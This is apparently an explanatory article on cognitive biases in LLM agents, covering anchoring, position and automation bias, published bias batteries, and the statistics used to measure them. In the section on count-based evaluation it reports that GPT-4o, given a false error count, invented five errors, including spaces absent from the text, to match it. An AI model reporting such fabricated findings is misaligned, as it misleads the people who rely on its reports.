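# Cognitive biases in LLM agents and the statistical tests that detect them

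## Cognitive bias in people and in LLM agents

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement. Psychologists introduced the idea to describe people, whose estimates often err in the same direction under the same conditions. Since the early 2020s, researchers have applied it to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then to LLM agents, which use such a model to search, run software and act over many steps. In an agent, a bias is a pattern of behaviour in which choices shift with a cue, a feature that should affect them less than it does or not at all. Typical cues are a number, a position in a list, a date or the name of a source.

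The word "agent" long had no agreed meaning in computing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, suggested in September 2025 that engineers had more or less settled on defining an LLM agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine or a database. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and this surrounding software together. A bias in an agent may therefore come from either.

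Suppose a user asks a research agent for a company's third-quarter revenue. The agent queries a search engine and gets ten results. It opens the top one, a news story that gives $4.1 billion, and then the fourth, the company's own filing, which gives $4.3 billion. It answers $4.3 billion. The trajectory is the full record of that run: the prompt, the query, the ten results, both documents, any reasoning the model wrote, and the answer. Developers also call it a "transcript" or a "trace"; OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide to scoring such records, uses the latter. The answer is correct, so checking answers alone would reveal nothing of interest. The trajectory also shows that the agent opened the top result first, and a few hundred trajectories would show whether it always does.

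### The 1974 paper

The modern study of cognitive bias goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). They proposed that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity with a few simple rules, or heuristics, which usually work well but sometimes fail in a predictable direction. They compared this with judging distance by eye. Distant objects look more blurred than near ones, so blur is a reasonable guide to distance, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day.

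In their best-known experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Two features of this design recur in nearly all the work on LLM agents. Subjects saw the wheel spin, so they had no reason to treat its number as information. And the bias could be detected only by comparing the groups, since any one person might have good reasons to answer 45.

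### What the agent departs from

Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* treats bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A coin, for example, is biased relative to a fair coin. Similarly, a research agent that opens the top search result in 60 of 100 runs can be called biased only relative to a stated rate at which it should open that result. A tester can use as the standard a known right answer, invariance to irrelevant changes, or reliance on a source in proportion to its accuracy.

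A known right answer is the simplest standard to apply. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. Both were far below the correct product, 40,320. For the research agent, the right answer is in the company's filing. A tester could ask about two hundred companies, each time putting a news story whose figure is too low at the top of the results, and count how often the agent's answer is too low.

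Not every error is a bias. An agent whose estimates are too high as often as they are too low is inaccurate, but its errors need not involve any cue. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes an earlier study that gave a series of cognitive tests to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Many of the model's wrong answers did not match any human bias. They came from calculation mistakes or from sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A test that counts every wrong answer as biased will overstate the bias.

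Often nobody knows the right answer, for instance when an agent recommends a laptop, but invariance still applies. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, gave this name to the principle that different descriptions of the same decision should lead to the same preference. People follow it when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it when they cannot. Their estimates in the multiplication problem also violate it, because they differ widely when the same product is written in two orders. A reader can see this inconsistency without knowing that the answer is 40,320. To test the research agent, one swaps the news story and the filing in the search results and runs the task again. This is called a paired comparison, because the two runs differ only in the cue. If the answer tends to move from $4.3 billion to $4.1 billion, position has influenced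 it.

An invariance test can mislead if the tester wrongly assumes that a cue is irrelevant. Document order, for example, can carry information, because search engines tend to put better pages higher. An agent can also pass the test and still have poor judgement. In the 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman made this point about a gambler who thinks tails is more likely after each head. His probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another and still conflict with the fact that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Similarly, an agent that copies the news story's figure whichever document comes first satisfies invariance but is wrong every time.

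Reliance in proportion to accuracy is the most demanding standard, because it allows a cue to matter but specifies how much. In one experiment from the 1974 paper, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" equal the starting odds times the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups had the same evidence, so their odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. The groups gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant, they said 50%, although they should have kept the starting 70% or 30%.

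The same arithmetic applies when a tool contradicts an agent. Suppose the agent can answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question unaided with 90% accuracy, and a tool returns the opposite answer. If the tool is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the agent's, the odds in favour of the tool are (0.7 × 0.1) to (0.3 × 0.9), roughly 1 to 4, and the agent should keep its answer. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 and the agent should switch. A count of how often an agent defers therefore can't show whether it defers too much unless the tool's accuracy is also known. Similarly, Anthropic advises developers to check that a research agent's sources are authoritative "rather than simply the first retrieved", so some preference for high-status sources is desirable.

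### Behaviour and psychology

"The model shows anchoring" can mean that its estimates shift with an earlier number, or that they do so for the same reason people's do. A well-run comparison is enough to support the behavioural claim, but the psychological claim also needs evidence about mechanism. The best recent attempt to get that evidence suggests that the behavioural claim can be true when the psychological one is false.

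Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. A line of context framed the purchase either as a treat ("recently earned a small reward") or as routine. Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat framing, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory being tested, people shift because context leads them to classify the purchase as a pleasure or a chore, which moves their attention between quality and price. If models worked this way, a treat framing should make them more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. Sun and colleagues tested this by varying prices and descriptions in small steps for the ten models whose output probabilities they could read. Of the combinations of model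 and framing, 26% showed both predicted changes, 12% showed the reverse of both, and 62% showed only one of the two predicted changes.

The models' choices look human, but the trade-off underneath mostly does not. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that matching behaviour would not establish a shared mechanism, since other mechanisms could produce the same choices, though a divergence counts against one. Their conclusion relies on the theory being right about people, because they compared the models with its predictions and with older human studies rather than putting the same questions to human subjects. They also raise the possibility that the shift is not a bias. A customer who mentions a treat may well want the nicer jar of jam, in which case the cue is relevant and a model that picks up on it is serving the customer.

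Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue for using bias batteries, sets of tests that each target one bias, as diagnostic probes. An ordinary benchmark may establish that a model can reason, while a battery checks whether the reasoning survives a misleading number, a claim of authority or a user who keeps objecting. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say a battery cannot prove that artificial agents think like humans, and they warn against both reading a human-like inner life into fluent behaviour and dismissing stable patterns of behaviour because a machine produces them. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment of its own, but it seems right given the results above, and people who build the tests have adopted much the same position. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for four families of bias, restricts the term "cognitive bias" to behavioural patterns that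 resemble human ones and attributes them to statistical correlations in training data.

A common account attributes human context effects to limited attention, which suggests that a model with more time to think should be harder to sway. Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen 3 models with and without written-out reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of framing on the models' choices, and it clearly increased the effect in two of the four. Remedies that make sense for people therefore need to be tested on each model.

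### Suspected sources

The origin of these patterns is less clear than their existence. LLMs are pretrained on human writing, which contains human biases, and developers then train them further on example instructions and human ratings of their answers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) suggested that this later stage may be partly responsible, because the instruction and feedback data may contain questions and answers much like those in bias tests. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared the two stages across 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the pretraining text has the larger influence. Agents have additional sources of bias. An agent's loop keeps producing material for its context, as Anthropic notes in an engineering post on context management, so the order in which material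 arrives can affect how the model uses it. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) adds retrieval and memory as sources. For example, an agent that manages a phone network might favor recent logs over the full history, or keep returning to one familiar data source. The tutorial presents these as illustrations of what could go wrong, not as measurements.

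### The statistical terms

An agent's behavior varies from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. The chance that such an agent succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. One changed answer in one paired comparison therefore means little, so researchers work with rates, meaning the share of runs that have a given outcome.

Differences between rates are measured in percentage points. When Sun and colleagues placed eight example purchases before a neutral question, the rate of premium choices was 49% when the examples were routine purchases and 74% when they were treats. That is a rise of 25 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 51% (25/49). Papers report both kinds of figure, and the relative one usually sounds more dramatic, especially when the starting rate is low.

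The null hypothesis is the assumption that the cue makes no difference. A tester might show the research agent two equally good documents in random order, 100 times, and find that it opens the top one 62 times. The expected number under the null hypothesis is 50. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from the expected number if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.02. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the effect, because with enough runs even a trivial preference produces a tiny p-value.

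A confidence interval estimates the size of the bias by giving a range of values for the true rate that fit the data reasonably well. For 62 out of 100, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 71%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The data here rule out an even split fairly well, but the bias toward the top position could be slight or strong.

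The number of runs matters more than people tend to expect. Six out of ten is nearly the same rate as 62 out of 100, but an agent with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as six to four in about three out of four sets of ten runs. It would produce one as uneven as 62 to 38 much less often in sets of 100. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often overlook the effect of sample size. They asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would, because small samples tend to stray further from 50%. Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same, and trained research psychologists made similar mistakes when they planned their own experiments.

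All of these calculations assume that the observations are independent, which is often false with LLMs. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) scored 101 candidate answers, from 0% to 100%, under a low and a high starting number and computed p-values from the 101 differences. Because all the scores came from the same few model evaluations, he cautioned that the p-values describe those evaluations and are not equivalent to evidence from 101 separate experiments. The same problem arises when a tester runs one question a thousand times and treats the result as evidence about questions in general.

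## The published lists of biases and the test batteries built on them

A tester first has to choose which biases to look for. The Cognitive Bias Codex, a popular infographic from 2016, shows 188 human biases. LLM researchers have published shorter lists, mostly by picking from such catalogues, and those lists miss some of the ways an agent can go wrong.

### How the lists came about

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ranked all 188 entries of the codex by the number of Google Scholar results for each in writing about managerial decisions. They took the top 30 but replaced three that they could not turn into an LLM test and two that duplicated others. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MindScope*, took 72 biases from Wikipedia's list of biases in decision-making. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is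 in the Details*, chose eight. Their team of computer scientists and psychologists left out special cases of a broader effect, effects without robust replications, and biases whose human mechanism seems irrelevant to an LLM.

*CogBias* sorts 11 categories of bias into four families by presumed mechanism: judgment, information processing, social beliefs, and habits of response that come from a model's training. Its own experiments give some reason to think there are two groups rather than four. When the researchers altered the models' internal activations to reduce bias, the first two families needed strong changes in early layers, while gentle changes in middle layers were enough for the other two.

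The tutorial on phone networks by Chergui and colleagues has the only list built around agents. For each of 14 categories of bias, it names the parts of an agent that the bias affects. Recency bias affects memory access and planning, groupthink affects negotiation between agents, and automation bias affects tool use, reasoning, planning and communication. A tester can use this to decide where in a trajectory to look. However, "reasoning" is among the affected parts for 10 of the 14, which limits how much the list narrows the search.

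Five biases bear directly on an agent that searches, reads and calls tools:

- Anchoring is the pull of an early value or item that should carry no extra weight.
- Recency bias is excess weight on the latest item in the context, or on the item with the newest date.
- Authority bias is extra weight on a claim because of its source's status, beyond what the source's accuracy warrants.
- Automation bias is acceptance of output from a tool or AI system without the checking that its error rate calls for.
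- Selection bias has two forms. In option selection, an agent chooses some options more often than others of equal merit because of position, label or wording. In evidence selection, it gathers or reads an unrepresentative part of the evidence.

The table shows where each appears. It leaves out *MindScope*, whose main text names only a few of its 72 biases.

| Bias | Chergui and colleagues (14) | *CogBias* (11) | Malberg and colleagues (30) | Knipper and colleagues (8) |
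|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recency | Yes, in one entry with primacy | Only as part of availability | No | No |
| Authority | Yes | None of its four measures | No | No |
| Automation | Yes | None of its four measures | No | No |
| Option selection | No; status quo bias is nearest | Yes, in two families | Only under the name "conservatism" | No |
| Evidence selection | Yes, as confirmation and survivorship bias | None of its four measures | Survivorship and confirmation bias are nearest | Confirmation bias is nearest |

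The two large batteries have no test for recency, authority or automation bias, which matter considerably for a system that reads dated documents from named sources and tools. Chergui and colleagues list all three, but their experiments address only anchoring, confirmation bias and excess reliance on recent data.

### One pattern under several names

Suppose the research agent favours whichever document it reads first. In the list by Chergui and colleagues, this could be anchoring, where early proposals skew later reasoning, or primacy, where the first observations get too much weight. *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the codex groups anchoring with responses to information overload and the primacy effect with limits of memory. *CogBias* instead classifies a preference for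 the first of two products as an information-processing bias and a preference for the first answer to an opinion question as a response bias. Researchers who study multiple-choice tests often call the same preference "position bias" or "selection bias".

Malberg and colleagues add another name, conservatism, which in psychology means revising a belief too little when new evidence arrives. They give the model three points in favour of option A and a conclusion that A is better, then three points in favour of B, and ask which it prefers. They repeat the test with A and B reversed. A model that consistently prefers the option introduced first counts as conservative. The test can't distinguish reluctance to revise a belief from a preference for the first item. A model that consistently preferred the second option would get a negative score for conservatism, although most people would call that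 recency bias.

"Availability" causes similar trouble. It originally referred to judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and recent examples come to mind easily. The tutorial's example of availability is an agent that overreacts to three recent connection resets, and its example of recency is an agent that acts only on the last ten minutes of signal measurements. A new case would be hard to classify confidently as one or the other. It would be just as hard to choose between anchoring, where the tutorial's example is an agent that sticks to a default power level, and status quo bias, where the example is a controller that avoids updating a cell's configuration.

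Overlapping names also make automatic detection harder. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 which bias to look for in an answer and gave it the criteria, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. On a separate set of 301 samples labelled by psychologists, GPT-4 was not told which bias to look for, and its accuracy was 34%. It reported a bias in about two-thirds of the samples that contained none. A system in which several copies of the model debated the candidate biases reached 70% accuracy. A developer who asks an LLM which biases a set of trajectories contains should therefore expect many false alarms.

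### Sorting by cue and by stage

Testers can avoid most of this confusion by describing the cue and the stage of the run it affects. Five cues cover most of the cases above: a number, an item's position, its date, the status of its source, and the type of its source (a person, a document, a tool or another AI system). The stages are gathering, when the agent decides what to search for and open; weighing, when it decides how much each piece of evidence counts; and choosing, when it picks an answer, a product or a tool.

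"The agent has a primacy bias" then becomes "position affects weighing", so a tester knows to vary position and measure weighing. Recency bias covers two effects, one of position and one of date. A tester detects the first by moving a document to the end of the context, and the second by leaving the document in place and changing the date printed on it. An agent could easily show one effect without the other. Authority bias is an effect of source status, and automation bias is an effect of source type.

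The stage matters because different faults can produce the same final answer. If the research agent reports the news story's $4.1 billion, it may have opened only the top result, or opened both documents and given more weight to the first. Shuffling the documents after the agent has opened them would detect only the second fault.

The scheme doesn't cover confirmation bias, which depends on the agent's own earlier hypothesis, or framing, which depends on wording, so a full inventory would need more cues.

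### Malberg's score

Malberg and colleagues built the battery that later studies reuse most in this literature, and its score has properties that affect how to read all of them. Each test consists of two versions of a decision. In the anchoring test, a model plays a manager who must allocate some share of a resource, with answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. With 200 management scenarios, 30 biases and five variants of each combination, there are 30,000 tests. The score for one test is

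m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

where a₁ and a₂ are the model's two answers, y₁ and y₂ are reference values, and k is +1 or −1 to give the result the right sign. In most of the tests this reduces to k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂). The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the two versions got the same answer.

Because the formula divides by the larger answer, equal shifts can get very different scores. With k as +1, a 20-point shift scores 0.22 between answers of 90% and 70%, 0.67 between 30% and 10%, and the maximum of 1 between 20% and 0%. A score of 0.4 therefore can't be converted into percentage points.

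The 20 models were from the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of them. Anchoring averaged 0.39 and framing 0.41. Two biases were strongly reversed, including status quo bias, where the models on average preferred change. The tutorial's warning that agents will keep their current configuration may be wrong for models like these, which is a risk with any list copied from human psychology.

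To compare models, Malberg and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the bias scores. The models averaged 0.36. A program that chose answers at random averaged 0.54, even though its signed scores averaged zero. If two answers are independent and uniform on a scale that starts at zero, the smaller is on average half the larger, so the expected absolute score is about 0.5. The absolute score therefore mixes bias with inconsistency. The smallest Llama model tied for the lowest absolute score, 0.32, and it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests. Signed averages for a single bias are much more informative than a ranking of models by absolute score.

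### Two more batteries

Knipper and colleagues ran the largest battery, on 45 models. The newest, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were from spring 2025. The team wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and phrased each resulting scenario at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. Running some models at several randomness settings brought the total to almost 2.9 million responses. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Larger models were generally less biased, though the improvement levelled off above about 32 billion parameters.

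These results are less certain than the number of responses suggests, because each template accounts for about 13,000 responses and only 40 templates concern anchoring. A bigger problem is that the scenarios have no matched version without the cue, so the percentages lack a baseline. One of the paper's example questions asks whether it is good, bad or neither when a room full of people start laughing as you enter. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed at random would appear biased 67% of the time.

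Some answers scored as biased look reasonable. In one test, a model had to say whether Benjamin, who has tattoos and wears a baggy designer shirt, or James, who dresses formally, was more likely to be a photographer. Only "it could be either" counted as unbiased. But clothes are weak evidence of occupation, and under Bayes' rule even weak evidence should change the estimate. This test belongs to the representativeness category, where the models did worst overall, and the scoring may explain part of that result.

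Knipper and colleagues' comparison of prompts is more useful because it changes the level of detail but keeps the scenario the same. Between the lowest and middle levels of detail, the share of biased answers fell from 28% to 13% in the availability tests, but rose from 33% to 48% in the tests of overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances. A model's level of bias evidently varies with the detail in the prompt, so a battery can't measure it as one fixed value.

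*CogBias* uses paired conditions. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases, respectively. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, when the expected rate was 36.8%. These position effects are large, and agents encounter ordered items every time they read a list of search results.

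*CogBias* uses a flawed measure of position independence, 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of first-option choices. A model that picks the first option half the time gets a perfect score, while one that picks it at the expected rate of 36.8% gets only 0.74. *CogBias* reports that warning the models about order improved position independence by 40.5%, but some of that gain could come from models moving toward 50% instead of 36.8%.

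### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave prominent model families many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people, and compared versions and sizes within each family. They separated questions about beliefs, such as how probable something is, from questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept. Large and advanced models often answered the belief questions rationally, while answers to the preference questions became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced.

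This distinction helps in reading the batteries, because a belief question usually has a right answer, while a human-like preference may not be an error. Knipper and colleagues illustrate their prospect theory category with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count taking the sure 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But plenty of sensible people would take the sure 100, and an agent acting for a cautious user should. A score averaged over this category and others like anchoring therefore mixes errors with preferences that may be reasonable.

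That explanation doesn't account for anchoring, which persists in strong models even though estimates are beliefs. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 gave the anchored answer 21% of the time and o4-mini 28%. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which reviews this literature, places LLM behaviour on a range between human biases and economic rationality. A single range may be too simple, because the review also cites findings that models discount future rewards more steeply than people do but choose between gambles more consistently.

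The evidence on remedies conflicts too. Bini and colleagues found that prompting models to decide rationally reduced their biases, but in *CogBias*, prompts meant to counter bias lowered accuracy on the judgment family by 4.4%. The prompts and tasks differed, so both results may be correct.

### From questionnaires to agents

Nearly all of these figures come from models answering a single prompt. Xie and colleagues tested 12 models, up to GPT-4, on 5,170 single questions, and then put GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through longer, scripted conversations. On the single questions, these two showed almost no sunk cost fallacy (persisting because of what one has already spent), planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) or unit bias (treating one whole portion as the right amount). All three were much more pronounced in the conversations.

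The extra turns alone may not have caused the biases. The scripts also included a second LLM that acted as a confederate to induce the bias, and a supervising LLM that corrected participants when they strayed from the scenario. The model under test played a character too, and in one investment scenario the sunk cost effect appeared when that character's decision style was aggressive but not when it was conservative. The experiment therefore shows that these models could exhibit the biases under social pressure in a role.

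*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) separates the effect of a biased message from the effect of having any message at all. It tests eight models, mostly from 2024 and including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on nine of Malberg's biases. Each test was run with no preceding message, with a neutral user message, and with a user message that expressed a human bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average absolute score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a neutral message therefore raised the score by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035. A study without the neutral condition would have attributed the net increase of 0.051 to the user's bias.

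Neutral messages raised the score in seven of the eight models, and biased content then lowered it significantly in five. A user's bias also didn't produce the same bias in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, an anchored user had no special effect on the model's anchoring. The planning fallacy was the only bias that rose in every model, which fits what Xie and colleagues saw. But Weerasekara and colleagues used absolute scores throughout, and these would also rise if a message merely made a model's two answers less consistent. The safest conclusion is that a score from an isolated prompt changes once anything comes before the question.

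By the time an agent answers a question, it may have read a dozen tool returns and several pages of its own earlier reasoning, and it has chosen most of that material itself. A test battery gives the model all its evidence, so it tests only how the model weighs that evidence and chooses an answer. A model that treats two documents evenly when both are in the prompt can still, as an agent, open only the top search result.

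Small biases can also add up over a run. Suppose an agent makes five searches and opens the top result each time with a probability of 60%, where 50% would be appropriate. It then reads only top results in 7.8% of runs instead of 3.1%. Later steps can also reduce an error. An anchored guess about a company's revenue, for example, does little harm if the agent then opens the filing. A questionnaire can't show whether a bias will grow or shrink, because that depends on what the agent does next. Controlled experiments on search agents have started to measure this directly.

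## Anchoring on the first number or document seen

An agent can anchor on an early number or document. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how strongly numbers anchor people's judgments, and LLM researchers have adopted their scale. Experiments on anchoring to documents are recent because they need an agent that does its own searching.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), began with a calibration group, who estimated a set of uncertain quantities without seeing any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates became the low and high anchors. Other subjects judged whether the true value was above or below one of these anchors and then gave their own estimate. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

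index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 20 and 80 and the median estimates are 35 and 53, the medians differ by 18 and the anchors by 60, so the index is 18/60, or 0.30. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 gave medians of 25 and 45, so the index was 20/55, or 0.36.

An index of 0 means that both groups gave the same median, so the anchor had no visible effect, though the estimates may still be badly wrong. An index of 1 means that the medians differed by as much as the anchors did, which would happen if everyone repeated the number they saw. The index falls below 0 when estimates move away from the anchor and rises above 1 when they overshoot it.

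The index doesn't show how far each anchor moved the estimates, but the calibration group helps with this. If the median without any anchor was 36, the low anchor in the first example moved it by 1 and the high anchor by 17, but the index would be 0.30 whatever the unanchored median was. Setting the anchors by percentile also matters, because an extreme anchor can shrink the index. With a high anchor of 8,000 instead of 80, a median of 60 would give an index of about 0.003, even though the estimates moved further than before.

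All of this assumes that the anchor is uninformative. An index of 0.5 would indicate a serious error if the number came from spinning a wheel. But if the number came from a colleague whose estimates are as accurate as yours and independent of them, the sensible response is to average the two estimates, which produces an index of 0.5 without any bias.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, builds this distinction into the test. Models see the same number under two descriptions, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, and the index uses logarithms, which suits quantities of very different sizes:

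index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For a true value of 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. Estimates of 650 and 550 would give an index of 0.167/0.811, or about 0.21. Jhang then subtracts the random-generator index from the reliable-source index. A model that scores 0.7 for the reliable source and 0.1 for the generator responds to where the numbers come from, while one that scores 0.7 for both is anchored. A low difference isn't always a fault, because a model can reasonably ignore both numbers if it can produce the right answer without them.

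### Numerical anchoring in language models

Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models: Llama-2-7B (the largest), Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. The questions asked what percentage of United Nations members are, for example, Asian, French-speaking or in the EU. Each prompt followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment by giving an arbitrary number, such as the place where a spinner stopped, then asking whether the true percentage was higher or lower, and then asking for an estimate. He ran five questions with anchors of 10 and 65, then repeated them with shifted pairs, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, always 55 points apart. He also ran the original question about African countries but left it out of the totals, since the experiment may have been in the models' training data.

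He turned the model's scores for the 101 possible percentages into probabilities that sum to 1 and computed the expected value, rather than sampling answers. This can detect an anchoring effect too weak to change the model's most likely answer.

The expected value rose with the anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was about 7 points, an index of 0.13. This is well below the human index of 0.36 from 1974, but Valencia-Clavijo offers that figure only as background because it comes from one question put to people, while his comes from five put to models. Shifts varied widely between models. Gemma-2B's were 14 to 34 points with the standard anchors, while Llama-2-7B's ranged from −6 to +53 points across both sets of anchors. On the EU question with anchors of 30 and 85, Llama-2-7B's expected values nearly matched the anchors, at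 31% and 84%, an index of 0.97.

Some of these models had little knowledge for an anchor to distort. GPT-Neo's expected value was between 40% and 61% on every question, including the one about South American countries' share of the UN, where the correct answer is about 6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 101 answers would have an expected value of 50%.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the number contributed to the output. He divided the prompt into four fields (the scene, the comparison, the question and the number) and ran every combination of fields filled in or left blank. The number's Banzhaf value is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the number is added. In Gemma-2B, this value was higher under the high anchor in nine of ten comparisons. The largest rise was 2.45 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies a probability by about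 11.5. In GPT-Neo, the value was lower under the high anchor in eight of ten comparisons, even though that model's estimates always moved up.

He concludes that behaviour and attribution capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity. Averaging may explain much of the mismatch, because each Banzhaf figure is a mean over all 101 answers and so rises whenever a high anchor makes percentages in general more likely. But an equal boost to every answer leaves the expected value unchanged. The attribution results are therefore weak evidence of whether the anchor pulls estimates towards itself, and the behavioural shifts are better evidence of anchoring.

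For larger models, the result depends heavily on the test setup. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, crossed nine Gemini, OpenAI and Llama models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The 2,430 anchoring indices ranged from negative values to above 1.0, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. Vaccaro argues that a researcher could choose a reasonable-looking subset and report strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro takes no position on whether LLMs anchor. Some of the spread may be noise, since each index uses a single question, but an index from one prompt template is still weak evidence about a model.

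Earlier studies also disagree about whether stronger models anchor less. Jhang reports that Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models, even with instructions to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Confidence may matter more than size. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites Owusu and Feldman's finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence follow it even when they are accurate. If that holds for agents, they will be most susceptible to anchoring on questions they have to look up.

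### Counts, scores and opening offers

In practice, the numbers an agent sees usually come from a user, an earlier assessment or the other side in a negotiation, rather than from a random source. These numbers may be informative, so it is hard to tell anchoring from a reasonable response.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in 123 English passages that each contained three to seven. Some prompts stated a false count, either two below or two above the true one. Going from the low count to the high one, a difference of four, raised the reported count by 3.28 to 3.74 in the four GPT and Claude models, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. The newest of these models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shift was 0.21 or less in the two Gemini models.

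An index above 0.8 could reflect anchoring or obedience to the prompt, which presented the count as a fact ("This text has exactly" so many errors) and told the model to find them. Yang says the design can't separate the two. It does show that the models matched the stated count without finding that many real errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error without a stated count. With a stated count of six, it reported the same error plus five false ones, including four spaces that weren't in the text. The Gemini models' low index is no sign of better judgement, because they missed two to three errors per passage on average in every condition.

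Earlier scores can affect how a model grades work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included prior scores. That prompt also differed from the plain one in other ways, so the drop cannot be attributed to the scores alone.

Negotiation results are even harder to interpret, because a buyer who moves towards a high opening offer may be anchored, or may have correctly inferred from the offer that the seller won't go much lower. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tried opening prices of $550 and $520 for a camera, and found that the average deal price was lower when the buyer went first. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) explained the anchoring effect to simulated sellers and had them open above their target price.

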